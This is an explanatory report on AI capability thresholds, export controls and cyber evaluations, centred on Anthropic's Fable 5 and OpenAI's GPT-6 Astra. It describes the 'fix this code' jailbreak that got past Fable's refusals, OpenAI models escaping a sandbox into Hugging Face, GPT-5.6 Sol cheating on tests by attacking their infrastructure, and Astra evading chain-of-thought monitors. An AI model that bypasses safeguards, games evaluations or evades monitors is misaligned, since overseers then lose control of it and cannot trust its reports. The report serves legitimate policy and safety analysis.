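California's definition of harm also sets different tests by type of danger. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model need only give a person expert-level assistance. For cyberattacks, it must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that designs part of a nerve-agent process for a chemist can therefore meet the definition, while one that gives a working exploit to a human hacker generally doesn't. The first test can apply to a component, but the second usually requires a model with tools and network access that can carry out an attack itself.

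### What counts as a model

SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. This is very close to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI *system*, which the EU adapted for its AI Act. Read literally, California's definition could include a chat window and its filters. This probably has little practical effect, because only the trained network has a training-compute figure, but it shows how easily the two terms are confused.

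Sun and colleagues found that the same confusion is widespread. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Most definitions in laws and standards trace back to the OECD, whose revisions made the ambiguities worse. The EU AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model".

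The definitions of "model" also fall into two groups. Some treat a model as what training produces, with its weights and architecture. Others treat it as a representation of something else, as a weather model represents the atmosphere. The second meaning is older and fits today's language models poorly, because it is hard to say what a fine-tuned chatbot represents.

Three disputes in the study show why the boundary matters:

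- A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them and not the underlying model because the parts they had added drew out the behaviour.
- Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the service, but the data may have remained in the model.
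- Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

Under the study's proposed definitions, even slight fine-tuning changes the model itself. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so whoever did it would normally not take on the provider's duties for the model.

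### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong filters on cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both versions to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

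The order did not explain the danger in detail. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's filters. It came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had given Fable code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches, and the researchers turned its output into scripts for testing them by hand. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

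According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no developer could release a new model. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

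If these results are right, the Amazon demonstration gave an attacker almost no uplift. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the researchers had used known and planted flaws, and success did not require Fable's full ability. Someone who asked Fable to fix more difficult code might have learned of flaws that the weaker models could not find. To settle this, testers would have had to try the same request on difficult, unknown flaws and compare the models again.

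### Finding bugs and fixing them

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, to review the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it works. But a model has to find a flaw before fixing it, and an attacker can study the patch to see where the flaw was. She had helped renegotiate the 2013 controls on intrusion software and thought the new order would harm defenders in the same way. In the newsletter *AI #173*, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would have to either stop blocking such requests or make Fable much worse at coding.

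About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, they accepted that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but said these models were "not uniquely good" at it.

The argument is convincing for single bugs, but it doesn't cover a whole attack. An attacker must usually combine several exploits, move between machines and avoid detection, and few requests to repair a file require any of that. Mythos attracted attention because it could find several flaws and chain them together on its own. A filter can therefore allow repairs and still block a request to build a chain of exploits, even though both begin with the same skill. But a patient user could ask for repairs one at a time and assemble the chain elsewhere.

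### Whether using a model is an export

The order named the two models, but it was unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible exports: the weights, the dangerous information a model might produce, and any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but Fable's users never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. A control on outputs might cover instructions for making export-controlled software. A ban on all access would be hard to justify unless the filters failed badly.

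Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that access is an export. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and a Fable user receives only answers. The department might reply that a foreign company could train its own model on millions of those answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Also, one of the two provisions in the order was written for military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from everywhere.

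A legal-technology company sued on 23 June. The department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the restrictions ended

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply it without a licence to more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials had considered the risk that the model would reach the wrong people and decided that the safeguards were adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Control over who could use the model evidently made up for its weaker filters.

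The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Moussouris and thezvi had been too pessimistic about whether the technique could be blocked, but Moussouris was right that blocking it would hinder defenders, and she later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

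Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 legitimate ones.

The order named the models, but the government acted because of a weak filter and relented after Anthropic improved it. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it changed the underlying model. Under the revoked 2023 definition, the new filter would have made no difference, because safeguards did not affect whether a model counted as dual-use.

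Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, "fix this code" would score low for added capability, but it would score high for discoverability, at least after the phrase had appeared in the news.

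## AI developers' own thresholds

California and New York let each company set the capability thresholds in its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is worth examining in detail because in September 2026 OpenAI decided that its GPT-6 Astra model had crossed the framework's highest cyber threshold, and released the model two days later.

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open a route with no precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches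 High. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards are also required during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

### Cyber thresholds joined by "or"

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning computers with decent defences, or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

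A threshold that requires a model to automate a whole cyber operation is system-level, since the model has to get into a network, move around in it and achieve the operation's goal. One that requires only finding and exploiting flaws is component-level, because someone still has to choose a target, deliver the exploit and use the access.

The Critical threshold has the same structure. It applies if "a tool-augmented model" can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if, starting from nothing more than a general goal, the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets.

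OpenAI's definition of Critical joins two conditions with "or", so a model needs to meet only one. Suppose one model is excellent at finding zero-days but can't find its way around a corporate network, while another finds no new flaws but can plan and carry out an original attack with stolen passwords. Both are Critical under this wording. If "and" joined the conditions, neither would be, although a criminal could run both models together and have everything needed for an attack. The drawback of "or" is more false alarms, because the zero-day model counts as Critical even if none of its users could do the rest of an attack.

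OpenAI's term "tool-augmented" complicates the distinction between components and systems. An exploit is only a component of an attack, but the model that writes it may have a debugger, a web browser and a scaffold, which together with the model form an AI system. OpenAI counts a model as able to find zero-days if it can do so with these tools, even if it can't in a plain chat window.

OpenAI also has a list of "research categories", which it studies but has set no thresholds for. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. This skill would let a model join separate exploits into a whole cyberattack. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with both this skill and High cyber ability might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. In July 2026, some OpenAI models escaped a sandbox when they broke into Hugging Face.

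### Biology and the equipment a model could use

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual assistance" means uplift, which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021.

Fixing the baseline year prevents a gradual increase from going unnoticed. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with 2021 tools, and five successive AI models each add one percentage point. None of the models looks dangerous compared with the one before it, but the novice's chance with the fifth is 6%, up from 1% with 2021 tools.

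The Critical threshold also has two parts. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

The words "can be connected" make this half of the threshold conditional. A model can meet it with no laboratory attached, as long as it could do the work if someone attached one. The threshold therefore applies to the model but depends on equipment that other companies make. A model that can direct every step of making a virus isn't Critical if there is a step that no laboratory robot can perform. It becomes Critical when somebody builds a robot that can, even though the model hasn't changed. To apply the threshold properly, OpenAI would have to follow the robotics market as well as its own test results.

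OpenAI's published tests for this level mostly concern whether a model could help an expert design something new. OpenAI ran four on Astra, and in each the model had to predict biological results, such as how mutations will affect a protein. Astra fell short of the provisional threshold on all four. These are reasonable tests of that ability, but none has the model operate laboratory equipment.

OpenAI treats a model as Critical for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Measuring the whole company's speed accounts for every bottleneck, including chips and staff. But by the time anyone could be sure of the result, AI progress would have been running at five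 times its old speed for months. OpenAI therefore calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with the research scientist test, which could give earlier warning.

### Why nuclear weapons are only a research category

OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but its framework has no High or Critical threshold for either. One reason is that a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which an AI model can't supply. Even perfect advice on bomb design would therefore be of little use to most terrorist groups.

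This argument is weaker for governments, some of which already have the material. OpenAI's description of the category does include a model that helps someone develop a nuclear threat faster without detection. Biological weapons also have physical barriers, since making one takes a laboratory and practical skill, but the barriers to nuclear weapons are higher. OpenAI's biology tests include whether a system can order precursor materials over the internet, which is not possible for highly enriched uranium.

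The other reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk by itself. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Secrecy makes nuclear capability hard to measure. OpenAI says it will consult the US government and that, in the meantime, it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons.

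### How OpenAI tests a model

OpenAI's thresholds are about what an attacker could get a model to do, so its testers try to get at least as much out of the model themselves. They use the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available, and they test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, it should also fine-tune the model during testing, because attackers would be able to fine-tune it too.

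Even then, OpenAI treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since someone may later invent a better scaffold. It must also reassess an existing model when a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune the model or adding major new features, makes the old assessment out of date.

Refusals can badly distort a score. On a 60-question multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions (63.3%) correctly, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. It declined to fully answer 16 others, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's real ability is somewhere between the two scores, and whether it passed depends on those 16 questions. OpenAI used the higher score, which is the cautious choice, although it also thinks the test may have become too easy to be useful.

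The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. No score automatically determines whether a threshold has been met, because the thresholds use words like "meaningful" and "many," and people have to decide whether those words apply.

### The case for calling Astra Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September.

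By then OpenAI had dropped "tool-augmented" from its paraphrase of the zero-day condition, which now began "The model can identify". This probably made no practical difference, because OpenAI still described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". But a reader who saw only the new wording might think the model could meet the condition unaided.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, describes several tests of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous leading model, and a dash means the card's text gives no figure.

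| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 100% | – |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 programs do without their source code | 99.2% in four attempts | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets, almost all through flaws not publicly known | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 86 solved | 34 solved |

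Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks. The flaws were public, and descriptions of them may have been in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but got full credit for taking control of the program through a different flaw, which it recalled from 2024. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger set of challenges that gives no credit for partial progress and checks that the model used the intended flaw, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

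To keep Astra from relying on memorized flaws, OpenAI assembled a new test set of 20 V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

The strongest evidence comes from two experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of Astra that could work on parts of the problem). The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

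In one experiment, Astra built a working chain of exploits for a widely used web browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished chain ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. In the other experiment, Astra took up to 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control of it.

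These results are mainly evidence that Astra meets the zero-day condition. OpenAI has not said which of the two conditions Astra meets, but it explains in plain language that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems", which describes the zero-day condition.

Even this is somewhat uncertain, because the condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described only two in detail, without naming them. Irregular, the outside security company, found that Astra could exploit zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, which helps to establish "many". But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may not contradict OpenAI's result, because Irregular tested without internet access and the two companies may define "hardened" slightly differently.

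There is less evidence that Astra meets the whole-attack condition. The operating-system result, which OpenAI calls an "end-to-end exploit", goes from a flaw to control of one machine, and the attacker must already have an account on that machine. The browser attack works only if the victim opens the file. Neither covers the rest of an attack on a company. According to the system card, Astra also completed 9 of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. This suggests that it can link many steps together, but not that its strategies were novel or its targets hardened, as the condition requires.

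OpenAI didn't need to settle this because the conditions were joined by "or". If they had been joined by "and", the company could reasonably have argued that Astra was still only High.

### How a Critical model reached the public

OpenAI judges a model's capability with safeguards removed, but judges its release with safeguards in place. It could therefore call a model's abilities critical and still sell access to it. Crossing the threshold requires OpenAI to protect the model but does not prohibit its release.

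Safeguards make a large difference. With its normal protections, Astra fully completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit. Under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, it completed 92%. Both groups of users have the same underlying model, but for writing exploits they have very different AI systems.

OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody requested. To guard against misuse, it trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers that monitor conversations and block some answers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, OpenAI also assesses the risk of whole campaigns as well as single answers.

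OpenAI tested for harmful actions by the model itself by recreating the situation behind the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard exploit tasks and left them an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

That is encouraging, but a later revision of the card cautioned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. One of the safeguards has also become weaker. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. A more capable model can therefore need stronger safeguards while making an existing one less effective, so a safeguard that was sufficient for the last model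 has to be tested again on the next.

OpenAI's leaders concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card summarizes the internal report that contains their detailed reasoning.

Under the framework's stricter rule for Critical models, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard". OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, stopped work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

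Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when Astra became Critical. In early August, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical and announced in the same post that the safeguards were adequate. By that timeline, OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so the full halt never applied.

OpenAI's published framework contains no Critical standard for safeguards, so outsiders have nothing to compare the company's safeguards with. OpenAI decided what would be sufficient while it was preparing to release the model. It can fairly reply that it acted early, as its framework recommends, and that waiting for certainty before strengthening security would have been worse.

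### The promised rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. By then, Astra was already suspected of being Critical.

No new version seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers legal duties such as those under the EU AI Act and leaves the older document in force. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, gave early guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe. In it, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

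OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the best indication of what the rewrite may look like. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and for what it can access. During research it relies heavily on isolation, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Since the Hugging Face incident, it no longer trusts a sandbox alone to contain them.

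OpenAI's 2025 framework already considered access. It lists "system architecture" among the possible safety arguments, which is the argument that a model can't cause harm because it has no way to act on the outside world. The stage reviews give access more weight, since a model could pass the review for a sealed research environment and fail the one for a customer's computer. OpenAI has since proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes.

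### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. CB-2 concerns help to more capable groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Version 3.3 made the definition of CB-2 more specific, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies.

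Both thresholds apply to a person working with a model, and the model's help must be enough to matter for the finished weapon. A model that answers every question about growing bacteria would not meet either threshold if its users still couldn't make a weapon. But testers can't have volunteers build weapons, so they test parts of the process and judge how much those parts would contribute to the whole.

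Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to a pure system-level one. It concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 after readers found it unclear. Applying such a threshold requires separating the effect of AI from that of extra chips or staff, which could also speed up progress.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to reduce the risk. The first version, in May 2024, had one cyber threshold for fully automating simple attacks on poorly protected organisations and another for enabling an amateur to carry out a severe attack. By September 2025 the company had replaced them with a single level, which a model reaches if it would help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The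 level for biological and other mass-casualty weapons is similar and covers help to attackers with low to medium resources.

| Threshold | What it requires | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber High | Automating whole operations, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Mixed |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | Mixed |
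| OpenAI, biology High | Help that enables a novice to create a known threat | Mixed |
| OpenAI, biology Critical | Helping an expert develop a new threat, or making one with connected equipment | Mixed |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Significant help towards a usable weapon, known or novel | Mixed |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI doubling the rate of progress | System-level |
| Google DeepMind, cyber and weapons | Enough added expected harm on a severe scale | System-level |

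OpenAI's cyber thresholds are mixed because either of two tests is enough to meet them. The novice threshold and Anthropic's CB thresholds are mixed because they apply to a model but depend on what a person could make with its help.

Google DeepMind's approach is the closest to what the public cares about, which is how much harm to expect. But expected harm depends on many things besides the model, including how many people would attempt an attack and how good the defences are. Suppose a model would help 200 criminal groups and raise each group's chance of carrying out an attack causing $1 billion in harm by one percentage point. The added expected harm is 200 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $2 billion. If there are only 20 such groups, it is $200 million. Competent analysts could easily disagree by that much about the number of groups, and testing the model would not settle the disagreement.

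OpenAI's approach avoids most of this guesswork because testers can see whether a model has broken into a browser. But the standard for a "hardened" system will rise as defenders fix more flaws, so a model that reaches the Critical threshold against this year's software might not reach it against next year's.

If a model's users already have good exploits, the model could cross OpenAI's cyber thresholds but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in February 2026.

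### Outside assessments

Critics had doubts about OpenAI's thresholds well before Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on AI Lab Watch, found the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but "underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". The reviewer was moderately worried about the thresholds, "especially for cyber", and also objected that OpenAI rarely says how confident it must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

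The Astra release supports this last complaint. OpenAI required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and published many test results, but its framework set no minimum refusal rate. A company could apply this standard honestly and still lower it a little with each release.

In the table of thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cyber is the only category whose High level requires safeguards against a misaligned model. A model that reached High in self-improvement could do the work of a good research engineer for every researcher at OpenAI, but the table would require only tighter security.

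Others objected to OpenAI's removal of the persuasion thresholds from the second version of its framework. OpenAI said the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing. He agreed that society would have to respond to AI persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

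Some organisations give overall grades to AI developers' risk management. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%, and rated no company better than "weak". These scores combine many factors, such as governance and transparency, so they are limited evidence of whether a particular threshold is in the right place. They also predate Astra, and the companies have since changed their practices. Anyone grading OpenAI today would have to decide how much credit to give for safeguards it has built and tested but not yet written into its framework.

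## Tests of single skills and tests of whole attacks

OpenAI called Astra Critical mainly because of tests of one skill, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Such tests are a good guide to danger only if models that do well on the parts of an attack also do well on the whole. In cybersecurity, researchers can check this by building a practice network and letting a model attack it. In biology, the best evidence is a laboratory trial with harmless materials.

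### The narrow tasks and "The Last Ones"

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs both kinds of cyber test on AI models. In its narrow tasks, a model has to break into a small, self-contained target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Each task tests a specific skill, such as web exploitation, cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty. A data analyst who knows little about security could attempt the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually take someone with at least ten years' experience.

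"The Last Ones" tests a whole attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps include scouting the network, stealing passwords, exploiting flaws and moving from one machine to the next. The model works through a simple scaffold with standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

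Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level narrow tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished it in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that result and says GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas Anterola and colleagues used a figure of 2 of 10.

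Several models have finished the attack since then. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it finished once in ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An early version of Claude Opus 5 finished in eight of ten attempts, according to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, which draws on Anthropic's documentation.

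| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Completed runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | – | 8 |

Another AISI range (a practice network for attacks), Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it. That version got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would have attacked the industrial equipment. The later version finished 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower seems to be harder than The Last Ones despite having less than a quarter as many steps, so the number of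 steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

### Why completed runs can rise suddenly

The product-of-steps model helps explain how an AI model could go from completing half the steps of an attack to often completing all of them within a few months. A simple version assumes that the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Chance at each step | Chance of completing 5 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
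|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step rose from 90% to 99%, its score on a test of one step would rise by a tenth, but it would be 21 times as likely to complete the whole attack.

Completing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and completing 6 in 10 corresponds to 98.4%. A test of one skill could easily miss that difference. In 40 attempts, a model at the lower rate would fail about 1.5 times on average and a model at the higher rate about 0.6 times. Many such tests would therefore give both models the same score.

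Ten runs of the whole attack are also a small sample. Three completions are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so some of the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because the later version also finished Cooling Tower.

The steps in The Last Ones are unlikely to be equally hard. If they were, a model that averaged 22 steps before failing would complete about 46% of its runs. By the same calculation, in ten runs Opus 4.6 should have finished about 2, Kimi K3 between 2 and 3, and the first version of Mythos Preview between 4 and 5. They finished 0, 1 and 3 respectively. With so few runs this could be chance, but a few unusually hard steps would produce the same pattern. A model that easily completes the first 16 steps but always fails at the 17th would average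 16 steps and finish no runs. If its next version can do the 17th step, it could finish many more runs despite having improved at only one thing.

Some direct evidence of such bottlenecks comes from GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

A larger set of networks shows a similar drop between early and late success. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to build ranges automatically by linking exercises that each contain one vulnerability. Its test set has 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. Leading models were much better at breaking into the early machines than at using those machines to move deeper into the network.

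### Good skills and poor attacks, and the reverse

Scores on narrow tasks roughly predict which models will do well on a whole attack. The models that struggled with beginners' exercises two years ago could not have taken over a network, and the models that finish The Last Ones are among the best on the narrow tasks. But the predictions are imprecise, especially when comparing models of similar ability.

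GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels, but on the range, The Last Ones, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it came out. If the narrow tasks measured everything that matters, models that matched on them should also have matched on the range.

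One explanation is that a long attack also requires planning, memory and recovery from mistakes, which a short exercise barely tests. AISI can't confirm this because a stalled run looks the same whether the model lacks the cyber skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing. AISI also treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

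Kimi K3 showed the opposite mismatch. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that OpenAI also used to test Astra, and it never produced an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network takeover, most likely because the takeover didn't require such a difficult exploit. An intruder who finds an administrator's password doesn't need to break a browser. Kimi K3's built-in safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of task.

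Opus 5 may be a similar case. Anthropic avoided some of the training that would have made it better at cyberattacks, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, judged it weaker than Mythos 5 at them. But AISI found the two comparable on The Last Ones. A rule based only on difficult exploits would therefore have underestimated both Kimi K3 and Opus 5 as attackers of poorly defended networks. This fits Irregular's approach of defining a threat by several combinations of skills.

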